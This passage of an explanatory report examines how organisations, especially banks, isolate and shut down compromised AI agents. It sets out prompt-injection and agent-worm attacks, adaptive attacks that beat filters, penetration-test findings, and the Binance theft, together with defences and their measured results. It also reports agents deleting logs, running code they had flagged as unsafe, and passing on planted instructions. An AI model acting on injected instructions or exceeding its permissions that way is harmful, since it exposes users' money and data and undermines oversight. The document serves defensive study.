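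Another survey gives better evidence of missing kill switches than the Wolters Kluwer result. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries and found that 42% lacked defined kill switches for AI models that cross preset boundaries. However, the survey covers AI models in general, many of which only make predictions, and SAS and Microsoft sell AI software.

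Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, told American Banker that a bank with a switch to shut off an agent also needs a rehearsed plan that sets out who can use the switch, what triggers it, what takes over and who informs regulators and customers. He doesn't count a switch as a control until the bank has tested it in production. Clear authority matters because a junior employee who notices something odd at night may hesitate to stop a payment system, and in the example each minute of hesitation costs up to $20,000.

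Automated systems can lose large sums within minutes, even when no AI agent is involved. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old program while installing new software. The program made millions of mistaken trades, and Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes, or nearly $10 million a minute.

Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, used the Knight case to warn about agents. But he also told American Banker that shutting down an agent in the middle of payments or fraud screening, with nothing to take over, is itself an operational incident. He recommends first slowing the agent down, then narrowing what it can do, then requiring human approval, and finally stopping it completely. This sequence makes sense when staff suspect a fault, but if they see money going to an attacker's account, they should stop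 the agent immediately.

### Why access can outlast revocation

A token carries its own signature and expiry time, so the payment service can check it without contacting the authorisation server that issued it. This is fast, and payments can continue if that server fails. But revoking the token doesn't change the agent's copy. Its signature is still genuine, so the payment service accepts it until it expires, unless the service receives notice of the revocation in some other way.

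The delay in cutting off a compromised agent can be long. Access tokens in Microsoft's identity service, Entra, last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

The payment service can check with the authorisation server at every request that the token is still valid. A revocation then takes effect at the next request, but each payment must wait for the check, and a server outage could stop all payments. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) contrasts this with continuous access evaluation, in which the server and the systems that accept its tokens exchange alerts about important security changes as they happen. A system that receives an alert can reject a token before it expires.

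The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to send these messages between different companies' products. According to API Evangelist, neither OAuth nor the login standard built on it has a way to tell a system that the holder of a one-hour token lost their job forty minutes after it was issued. The framework and its two main profiles, one for changes to sessions and devices and one for account takeovers, became final specifications on 2 September 2025.

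Signals also take time to arrive. Microsoft aims for almost immediate enforcement but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. A signal delayed that long would not reduce the loss in the invoice example, where the token had only 15 minutes left. If the token had an hour left, the same signal would cut the possible loss from $1.8 million to $900,000.

Because revocation is faster, Microsoft lets tokens in such sessions last up to 28 hours. It considers this just as secure, since events rather than expiry now end access, but the organisation becomes more dependent on the signal getting through. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a December draft of NIST's guidelines on tokens, takes a similar approach. It sets baseline lifetimes but allows flexibility where systems can revoke tokens and detect compromise.

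Continuous access evaluation is more limited for agents than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the version for software covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to services such as email and files. Developers have to opt in, and it doesn't cover managed identities, a common type of software identity whose credentials Microsoft handles. A bank's payment service would need its own way to receive revocations.

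The accounts department can avoid much of the delay by blocking the agent's identity at the payment service. If the agent reaches its tools only through a credential proxy, the department can block it there instead. It must also set the token service to refuse renewals.

### Finding what the agent started

Stopping one agent may leave others running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents can start sub-agents and pass on tasks in ways that operators don't always see. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that staff may have to stop each sub-agent separately. It proposes a system in which revoking an agent's credential also invalidates every credential derived from it. This would cut off even sub-agents that nobody has found yet, but only from systems that check for revocation.

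The organisation therefore needs to have a record of each delegation before a compromise occurs. The agencies advise letting agents delegate only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. An investigator can then follow the compromised agent's transaction numbers to everything that acted for it.

A compromised agent can also leave harmful changes behind. The invoice agent might have scheduled a payment for next week, created a rule that forwards the mailbox to an outside address, or saved a false note that another agent will later read. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that undoing an agent's changes repairs only the copies and consequences that investigators have found. If another agent has already summarised the false note, deleting the note won't correct the summary.

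### Keeping a record the agent can't alter

An investigation depends on logs, and an intruder who controls an agent may try to erase them. An agent can also erase logs by following instructions, as the software-update agent did when it cleaned up the firewall logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it.

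The programs around the agent should keep the record instead. The token service logs each token it issues and the payment service logs each payment, and both send copies to a machine with different administrators. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. An intruder who controls the entire log could rebuild the chain, so the department should store the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

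The agent's own explanation of its actions is worth keeping, but a hijacked agent may give a false one. The payment service's record of what it received is more reliable.

Investigators also need to examine the agent itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* advises quarantining it and tracing its effects before deleting anything, since a hasty repair can destroy the evidence. Staff should first cut off the agent's access, then copy its memory, instructions, tools and files, and only then delete its sandbox.

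### Replacing the agent

Installing a new model may not end the incident, because the hidden instruction could remain in the agent's memory or settings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers agents with a hidden flaw that waits for a trigger, recommends using a known good source to rebuild each part that can change. Staff should rebuild the agent's memory from records whose origin they can trace, because restoring the whole database could also restore the attacker's text. Ordinary agents should have no access to backups, and at least one backup should be offline or under separate administration.

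Work has to continue while a compromised agent is cut off. Some US banks are preparing backup plans for the loss of an agent, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), and a hospital needs procedures that let clinicians carry on safely. In the accounts department, clerks can go back to matching invoices by hand if they still know how and have access to the orders. They would be slower, so the department should decide in advance which suppliers to pay first.

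The replacement should get a new identity and new credentials, so that nothing the attacker copied still works. It can start with a low payment cap and a requirement that a clerk approve every payment. The department can relax these limits once the payment service's records show that the agent is paying the right suppliers the right amounts.

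## How well does isolation work when it is tested?

The evidence on isolation comes from controlled tests, penetration tests and surveys. In controlled tests, researchers run prepared attacks against a protected agent and count how many succeed. The results show whether a control works against those attacks, but not whether it would stop others. In penetration tests, specialists try to break into a real product with its owner's permission. These tests show how controls fail in practice but not how often. Surveys cover many organisations but depend on what their staff know and choose to report.

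### Limiting what a tool can reach

Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent uses tools through tool servers, which are small programs that people often download and run on their own machines. A tool server usually has the same access as the user who started it, so a server that looks up places on a map can also read that user's secret keys.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) adapts Android's permission system to this problem. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the internet. When the server starts, the user approves specific permissions, such as access to one folder or one web address. The server then runs in a container that blocks everything else, and the language model plays no part in enforcing the limits.

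The team first wrote a malicious server that tries to steal a secret key. It succeeded when it ran without restrictions. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it anywhere, and in the full sandbox it couldn't read the key at all.

AgentBound was then tested against 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It fully stopped eight, including two that secretly switched to an attacker's address. It failed against five and stopped only some of the attacks from the last one. One of the five contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers it made through a different tool. The container did not block these transfers because that tool had permission to make them.

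Someone also has to write the manifests. Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 to check the result. The reported accuracy was 80.9%, but only about 21 developers gave a verdict. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which allows a more informative comparison. The drafts matched 96.5% of the individual decisions in those manifests and were identical for 28 servers. Most of the errors left out a permission, which would make a tool fail rather than expose anything.

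The container slowed the servers only slightly. It delayed startup by at most about 0.4 seconds and each operation by less than a thousandth of a second on average.

### Planning before reading

A container can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it needs. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, addresses this by setting the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted content.

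Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice if it matches the order. One model, the planner, receives only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount, compares it with the order and pays if the two agree. Conventional software runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and supplies the amount. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step to the program, because the planner is never given the invoice.

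The text can still change a value, such as an account number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), and checks those labels against rules before each tool call. A rule might forbid payments to an account number that came from an invoice.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original tests. In one, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a document, which the attacker had altered. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review, but the test counted this as a successful attack.

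Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks and attacks. They tested two models on 16 tasks combined with nine attacks. With CaMeL's rules on, none of the 588 completed attack runs succeeded, but the agent finished only 37.5% of its tasks even without an attack. With the rules off, it finished 67% to 71% of its tasks, and five of 622 attacks succeeded.

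Most of the protection in this test therefore came from planning first. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool that a plan for that task would never include. The rules stopped the few remaining attacks, but the agent completed only a little over half as many tasks. A bank might accept that trade-off because a single fraudulent payment can be large, but staff would have to do the tasks the agent didn't complete.

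The labels had gaps too. For example, Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted.

### Getting more of the work done

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language that tracks labels throughout and gave a computer-checked proof that it does so correctly. Their agent, Randori, can make exceptions to the rules, but its planner must write them into the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

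Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, about as many as CaMeL without its rules. With only 16 tasks, these rates are uncertain by about 20 points either way. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both involved a task like the one CaMeL had failed on, in which the agent had to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it. Forbidding exceptions blocked this attack too, but lowered task completion by 10 to 13 points. Labels can't separate the real instructions from the false ones here, because both come from the same file.

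*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change its plan as it works and checks only the values that could cause harm, such as the payee of a transfer. Before the task starts, a model that sees only trusted information decides which sources may supply each value. These can be the user's request, a sender named by the user whose identity the system has verified, or the user's own protected records. When the agent tries to make a payment, conventional software checks that the payee appears in a permitted source. The payment service in the invoice process likewise takes account numbers only from the supplier records.

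With ROPE, only 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded across four models on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, and the agents kept up to 84% of their normal task completion. CaMeL completed no tasks on this test. However, all four models were fairly old, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that stronger models generally lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions.

Across all of ROPE's tests with fixed attacks, 51 attacks got through. In 23, the agent repeated the attacker's recommendation in its answer to the user, without using a tool. In 21, it sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, through a channel the task legitimately used. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to a source the attacker could edit.

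ROPE also blocks some legitimate work. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. An accounts department can avoid this by registering each supplier before paying its first invoice.

### When the attacker adapts

Testing with fixed attacks can make a defence look better than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with five models, using a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds. The only feedback it received was how often earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a filter trained to detect hidden instructions, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones.

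Rewriting helped much less against defences that restrict what the agent can do. CaMeL was the most effective overall, although it reduced task completion the most with four of the five models. ROPE also did well, but the same researcher led the work on both ROPE and AutoDojo, so the test was not independent.

The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. Without any defence, 87.5% of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions some outside content contained, compared with 43% to 64% when the request was more specific. An organisation can therefore lower the risk by giving its agents precisely defined tasks.

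The results below come from different tests, so the controls can't be ranked by comparing percentages. The results show what enforces each control and what its drawbacks are.

| Control | What enforces it | Attacks that succeeded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | Container | 5 of 14 servers, and part of a sixth | Up to about 0.4 seconds at start-up |
| CaMeL with its rules | Software outside the model | 0 of 588 | Task completion fell from 67–71% to 37.5% |
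| Randori | Software outside the model | 2 of 1,296 | No clear loss compared with CaMeL without its rules |
| ROPE | Software, using sources that a model chose in advance | 0.2% to 0.3% | With GPT-4o-mini, completion fell from 46.7% to 36.7% |
| PIGuard | A trained filter | With GPT-4o-mini, 0% of fixed attacks and 28.0% of rewritten ones | Completion fell by a quarter to a half |

Containers and label checks work the same way whether or not hidden text has fooled the agent. Filters and warnings in the agent's instructions depend on a model recognising or resisting the attack. ROPE depends partly on a model, which chooses the permitted sources, but its final check is fixed. When Ma and colleagues had cheaper models choose the sources, up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Forbidding those models to loosen the default rules stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its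 tasks.

Newer models resist many known attacks without added defences. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, GPT-5.5 withstood all 949. The researchers warn against reading this as general immunity, because the attacks were fixed in advance and adaptive attackers in other tests have beaten every leading model included.

### Attacks on working products

Simulated tasks leave out the shortcuts that developers take in real products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. One was an assistant that diagnoses software bugs and proposes fixes, and the other was a platform where customers build and run their own agents. The testers had the assistant's source code and an isolated copy of the system, which saved time, but they believe a determined outsider could have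 worked out much the same information.

The team ran its own commands on the machines behind both products. An attacker targeting the assistant needed only permission to report a bug, and then had to wait for a developer to ask the assistant about it. From there the team reached shared storage that held copies of customers' code, so one hijacked task could expose the data of unrelated customers.

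Both products ran agents in containers with too much access and no effective limits on outgoing connections. The platform's containers also held security certificates and details of internal services, and kept some files after a session ended, so another user might find them.

Several weaker safeguards failed too. The assistant's developers treated a user's request for help as consent to everything the assistant then did, but an attacker could hide instructions from that user. A list of permitted commands didn't work because some permitted commands could start forbidden ones. The company's existing monitoring missed the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service. On the platform, the model's output described a piece of code as possibly unsafe, but the model still ran it.

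Eykholt and colleagues report few boundaries that held. In one case, the assistant worked on its own copy of the code, so hijacking it did not directly change the customer's original. But the attacker could still distort the fix the assistant proposed, and a developer might accept it.

Tests of two products can't show how common these flaws are, and the makers may have since fixed them. The tests mostly show that isolation was missing, not that strong isolation failed. Still, they undermine the assumption that a company's normal security reviews will make its agents safe.

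The same team reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. OpenClaw includes sandboxes and lists of permitted users and tools, but its main session runs outside the sandbox by default. Its access rules also apply at several levels that interact in complicated ways, so an owner can easily weaken the protection by mistake.

### Do organisations with narrower access have fewer incidents?

Teleport (2026), which sells access-management software, commissioned the survey behind the widely repeated claim that organisations whose AI systems have too much access suffer 4.5 times as many incidents. In December 2025, Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders at organisations with between 500 and more than 10,000 employees. The respondents were in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

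When the survey asked whether AI systems often have more access than a person in the same role would get, 51% answered "yes, slightly" and 19% "yes, significantly" (Pitts, 2026, *2026 Research*). Organisations with over-privileged AI had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that limited AI to the access its task needed.

However, these rates appear to include incidents that respondents only suspected. Across the whole sample, 35% reported a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one. Teleport's press release doesn't give the size of each group. If the 17% is the rate among everyone who did not report excessive access, that group contains about 60 organisations, and roughly ten of them had an incident. A few different answers would change the ratio considerably.

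The survey also can't show that access caused the incidents. A company that uses AI more heavily will probably give it more access and have more opportunities for something to go wrong. In Teleport's results, organisations that felt confident about their AI had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the others, and Pitts suggests that the confident ones have deployed more complex agents. More complex deployments could also explain part of the link between access and incidents. Incidents might even have influenced the answers about access, since a team that has just had one is more likely to decide that its AI had too much access.

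Pitts still concludes that least privilege can reduce incident rates by up to 4.5 times. The survey doesn't support that conclusion. It also covered more than agents, since its definition of AI in infrastructure included chat tools for engineers, compliance automation and several other uses. A stronger study would follow the same organisations before and after they narrowed their agents' access and count only confirmed incidents.

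### Does isolation stop the spread between agents?

Ring-fencing is supposed to protect other agents when one is compromised, but most of the controlled tests above involve only one agent. *Agents of Chaos* documented harmful rules passing from one agent to another but gave no rates. Several other experiments from 2026 do measure this spread.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* tests the setup closest to an office workflow. The researchers divided the tools in the AgentDojo tasks among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. In the banking tasks, one agent handled transactions, another read files and a third managed account details. They ran 949 attacks with each of five models under three arrangements. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL reduced this to 0.2%. The rate fell to zero when the researchers also kept data apart from instructions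 in calls between agents.

Every successful attack on separately protected agents had crossed from one agent to the next. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Hidden text in the applicant database passed through two agents without affecting their plans. The orchestrator then included the summary in its instructions to a third agent, which treated the hidden text as part of those instructions and also emailed the data to an outsider.

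The agents completed fewer tasks when their handoffs were protected. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6% of the divided tasks without CaMeL, 73.2% with each agent protected separately and 66.0% with the handoffs protected as well. The older GPT-4.1 fell from 78.4% to 24.7%. The researchers left CaMeL's rules about values switched off, so they did not test whether an attacker could change a payment amount.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attack could keep spreading by itself. On a closed network of unmodified OpenClaw agents, the attacker sent a single message meant to make an agent save the attacker's instructions in its startup settings and pass them on to other agents. This worked in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. The rate rose to 82% when the attack spread through a malicious add-on. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent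 Systems*, attacks that used an add-on or a web address passed through more than four agents on average, in tests that stopped at five. Attacks that relied on agents repeating the text averaged three agents, because the models gradually garbled it.

In this experiment, no attack completed the full cycle when each agent ran in a temporary sandbox and couldn't change its permanent settings. Blocking dangerous commands was less effective, because an agent that failed to run the harmful command could still keep the instructions and pass them on. Monitoring that looks only for damage would miss such an agent. Zhang and colleagues also examined public OpenClaw configurations and found none with the effective controls switched on.

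An attack can spread between AI assistants that have no direct contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes 36 simulated settings, some in healthcare operations, in which 3 to 12 people each had an assistant with its own private memory. The assistants could not exchange messages, but their users shared reports and other files. One doctored file could plant instructions in an assistant's memory, and the assistant then added those instructions to files it wrote later. In the larger settings, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight steps.

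The main version of this attack relied on each assistant sending its files to an outside service that restored the hidden instructions. A strict egress allowlist would block that service, so the assistants would have to reproduce the instructions from memory, and the instructions tend to degrade at each step. This is a good reason for a hospital to restrict outgoing connections even for an assistant that never communicates with another agent.

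The spread of a compromise also depends on how many other agents each agent can reach. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied harmful ideas passing between pairs of agents and gives a rough rule. If each meeting has a probability *p* of infecting the other agent, the idea tends to spread exponentially once infected agents each meet more than 1/*p* others, or more than five when *p* is 20%. Work queues that connect each agent to only one or two others can therefore stop an outbreak even if some messages still get through. Much of this benefit is lost if an orchestrator exchanges free text with every agent.

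*INFA-Guard* (2026) let malicious agents act for one round and then compared different responses. When the response dealt only with the original attackers, attack success was 11% higher in attacks through memory and 30% higher in attacks through tools than when it also treated the agents those attackers had infected.

These experiments support the use of sandboxes, protected handoffs and limits on outgoing connections, but they provide little evidence about separate identities or narrow credentials. To test those, researchers could run the same payment workflow with a shared login and with a separate, limited identity for each agent, a comparison none of these experiments makes. They would take over the same agent in both versions and count the accounts, records and other agents it could reach.

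## What do banks do, and what do financial supervisors expect?

Banks have started to isolate their agents without waiting for such a comparison. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how the models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' systems had similar weaknesses. Reuters reported this in November 2026, in an article that Hindustan Times printed. The article's description of the banks' controls comes from unnamed people, with more sources for some controls than for others.

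| Control | Sources | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what agents can reach, such as separation from critical systems | Four | In use at a number of banks |
| Kill switches, and ways to notice an agent using an employee's credentials | Four | Under review |
| Keeping passwords, activity records and security controls away from agents | Three | Partly older controls that banks have tested or extended |
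| Narrower credentials, and test systems kept apart from daily operations | Two | In use |
| Managing agents through the bank's existing system for identities | Two | In use |
| Limits on how long an agent works and how much it does | One | In use |
| Backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One | In testing |

These counts don't show how many banks use each control, because several sources may have described the same bank. The sources knew of no bank that had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but this is only mildly reassuring because banks are still working out how to detect an agent using an employee's login.

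One source concluded that written instructions alone may not keep an agent from taking unwanted actions, which explains why nearly all the controls work from outside the model. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist formerly at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal. Banks therefore put more emphasis on monitoring agents in use.

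Most of the controls isolate an agent's identity or the systems around it. None of them covers what one agent passes on to another, which was the weak point described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

### Practice at named institutions

JPMorganChase published its approach, *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026), four months before the Hugging Face incident. The bank matches safeguards to what an agent can do. A confined, read-only agent gets lighter controls. An agent that processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and has authority to act externally needs continuous enforcement and oversight, because it could do more damage.

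This is the bank's version of Willison's lethal trifecta. Meta's Rule of Two normally rules out the full combination, but JPMorganChase accepts that some agents will have it and relies on the controls around them.

The bank also warns that actions can be harmful in combination even if an agent has permission for each one. It therefore wants checks when an agent acts, as well as when engineers build it, and records that reveal tampering. It also wants data labelled for sensitivity and permitted uses, and systems that enforce those labels wherever the data go. CaMeL applies a similar idea to the values inside one agent's plan, but a bank would have to make such labelling work across hundreds of systems and its suppliers. The bank's statement sets out principles but describes no particular agent and reports no tests, so outsiders can't judge how much of it the bank has put into practice.

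BNY, a New York bank that holds securities for other institutions, was using two types of AI agent in June 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report on "digital employees" with company logins. One type looked for vulnerabilities in the bank's systems and wrote code to fix them, then asked a human manager for approval. The other validated payment instructions. Neither had broad access to information across the company.

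The first type follows the separation of duties. A compromise of the second could do little damage if the agent can reject a payment but not create or alter one, though the published account doesn't give its exact permissions. One of Reuters' sources also said banks now treat agents more like employees. The comparison is useful for assigning responsibility, but it doesn't justify giving an agent all the access that goes with an employee's job.

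Robinhood, a US brokerage, isolates money as well as identity. It offers accounts for customers' agents with separate funds and limits, so an agent that goes wrong can lose the money in its own account but not the customer's other savings.

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance chose differently in August 2026 when it launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on customers' accounts. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes a platform with no built-in loss limits. Customers can set limits by giving the agent a subaccount. Both designs allow a ring fence, but at Binance the customer has to set it up. Zhang and colleagues examined public OpenClaw configurations and found that optional protection often goes unused.

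### Why banks block customers' own agents

Many customers give an agent their bank username and password instead of connecting it through a special account. Morgan Stanley, JPMorganChase, Bank of America and Citigroup have restricted outside agents, and Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised ones, including Meta's assistant Muse, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

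A customer may want an agent only to summarize the month's spending, but the login they share with it may also allow transfers. The bank also can't withdraw the agent's access without locking out the customer.

Shared passwords also weaken the bank's defences against ordinary theft. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that banks can't reliably distinguish a customer's agent from a malicious program. If a bank lets automated logins through because many are legitimate, it loses one of its better signs that a thief has the password. Blocking agents on the website doesn't keep them all out, since some have reportedly contacted bank call centres.

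It is uncertain how Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The rule was not written with AI agents in mind. It usually makes a bank bear most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer if the customer reports it promptly. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by a person the customer had given the login to, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Wells Fargo and JPMorganChase are changing their customer agreements to set out liability more clearly.

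Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to whichever outside account pays the most interest, and Business Today notes that banks could lose cheap deposits as a result. The security concerns are real, but they don't require a complete ban, which would also protect a bank from competition.

Read-only connections are a middle ground. Citigroup allows limited access through approved open-banking providers, which retrieve financial information over controlled connections. Schwab is developing a Model Context Protocol connection that lets agents retrieve balances and do research but not move money. The protocol doesn't make access read-only, so that limit depends on the permissions Schwab sets. With read-only access, a hijacked agent could not move money out of a customer's account, but it could still leak the balances.

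European law already takes this approach to some extent. Under the second Payment Services Directive, companies that read customers' payment accounts or start payments for them must be authorised or registered, and must identify themselves to the bank when they connect. For most online payments, the customer must also approve a specific amount and payee. This requirement resembles the detailed payment tokens that Lodderstedt and colleagues describe, although the rules predate AI agents.

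### The Binance theft

The closest thing to a test case in finance is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record). North Korea rejects the accusation. Binance's preliminary report of 3 November describes a months-long operation that depended on a series of weaknesses.

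The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team wanted to install an AI coding tool. The engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who else was on the team.

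In September one of the attackers posed as a project director and approached another engineer through a real job site. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026), a Futurism article, describes interviews with a fake HR representative and a fake chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a test assignment containing malware, which replaced part of a real development tool and let the attackers send commands to the computer. Binance's security software didn't recognise the malware, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*.

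On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet engineers' devices. The Block reports that one of the devices had permission to deploy containers, which would let the attackers start their own program inside the exchange's infrastructure. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a script that launched the theft.

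The script gave the attackers access to the service that signs cryptocurrency transactions. Besides the XRP, they took about 18,270 bitcoins, according to Fakti. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at Immunefi, said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that no keys had leaked, because Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals. In his view, a secure key offers little protection once attackers control software that has permission to sign.

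A credential proxy has the same weakness, so the service that holds the key has to check the request as well as who sent it. If Binance's signing service had checked each withdrawal against a customer's order, or enforced its own limit on total withdrawals, the attackers might have stolen far less. The published accounts don't show which of these checks existed or how the attackers bypassed them.

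The Binance attackers also removed evidence as they went, using what chief executive Richard Teng called a self-destruct mechanism. US banks keep activity logs away from agents to guard against this loss of evidence.

Afterwards, the thieves moved the money faster than most defenders could follow. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thought the laundering was automated with human oversight rather than run by an AI agent, so ordinary scripts were apparently enough.

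### How much did the AI tool matter?

The press accounts of Binance's report establish little about the tool. They agree that it helped the attackers reach two other engineers. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) says it gave them control of those engineers' "wallets", while The Block, Fakti and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) refer to the engineers' devices or systems. Devices or systems would fit the later steps better, since the attackers went on to use one of the computers.

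ITPro writes that the attackers took advantage of a flaw in the tool. Binance's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", is less specific. The attackers might have exploited a software flaw, planted instructions for a model to read, or used access the first engineer already had. The accounts don't establish whether the tool was an agent that chose its own steps, or whose identity it used.

These details determine which control would have helped. A separate identity with narrow access would have limited a tool that could reach every engineer's machine. Stricter rules about who could give the tool work might have stopped an outsider from using it through a colleague's computer. Neither control would have fixed a flaw in the software that enforced those limits. Binance says it has rebuilt or strengthened its internal AI tools and access controls, but has not given details that could help other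 attackers.

Landymore's headline puts too much weight on the first step by blaming employees who were "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from instructions in ordinary language). The engineer in June was only trying to install a coding tool, and the harm came from a false advertisement for an ordinary installer. Binance also dealt with that infection, although the information the attackers gained from it helped them later.

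Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permission didn't require an AI model. Segal calls the hack the first large incident in which the public record gives reason to ask what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, but this argument doesn't depend on that product.

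Segal's reading fits the known facts better. The AI tool connected one compromised computer to two more valuable ones, but the attackers still needed permission to deploy a container and access to the signing service. Removing the tool would probably have delayed them and might have stopped them. Binance had blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year, so this opponent had many other methods to try. Narrowing the deployment permission, or requiring a second person to approve each new container near the wallets, would have protected the exchange against attackers however they got that far.

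Such a theft can also be slow to detect. Segal points out that an employee who reports a suspected fake job interview has to admit to having looked for another job, and he recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. He has no evidence that anyone at Binance kept quiet for this reason. He also advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, which would have contained the September assignment even if nobody had suspected it.

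### Duties that bind financial firms

The law already requires banks and brokers to control access to their systems. Most of the rules don't mention AI agents, but they apply to agents as they do to other software a firm runs.

| Text | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act and its technical standards | EU financial firms, including authorised cryptocurrency businesses | Binding |
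| Federal standards for protecting customer information | US banks | Enforceable, with some choice of measures |
| Federal incident notification rule | US banks | Binding |
| Market access rule | US brokers with direct access to exchanges | Binding |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | US brokers | Guidance |
| Financial Stability Board's 2026 sound practices | Financial firms and authorities internationally | Guidance |

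The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, comes closest to requiring ring-fencing. Article 9 obliges firms to limit access to data and systems to what approved activities need. Firms must also design network connections that can be cut or segmented instantly to prevent contagion. An EU bank therefore needs some way to disconnect a compromised system.

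DORA's technical standards on risk management are also binding, and they add several duties that bear directly on agents:

- Firms must be able to identify uniquely the people and systems that access their information.
- They must grant access by least privilege and review it at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.
- They must prevent combinations of access rights that could be used to get round controls.
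- They must limit shared accounts as far as possible and be able to trace actions to users.
- They must separate production from development and testing, and protect logs against tampering.

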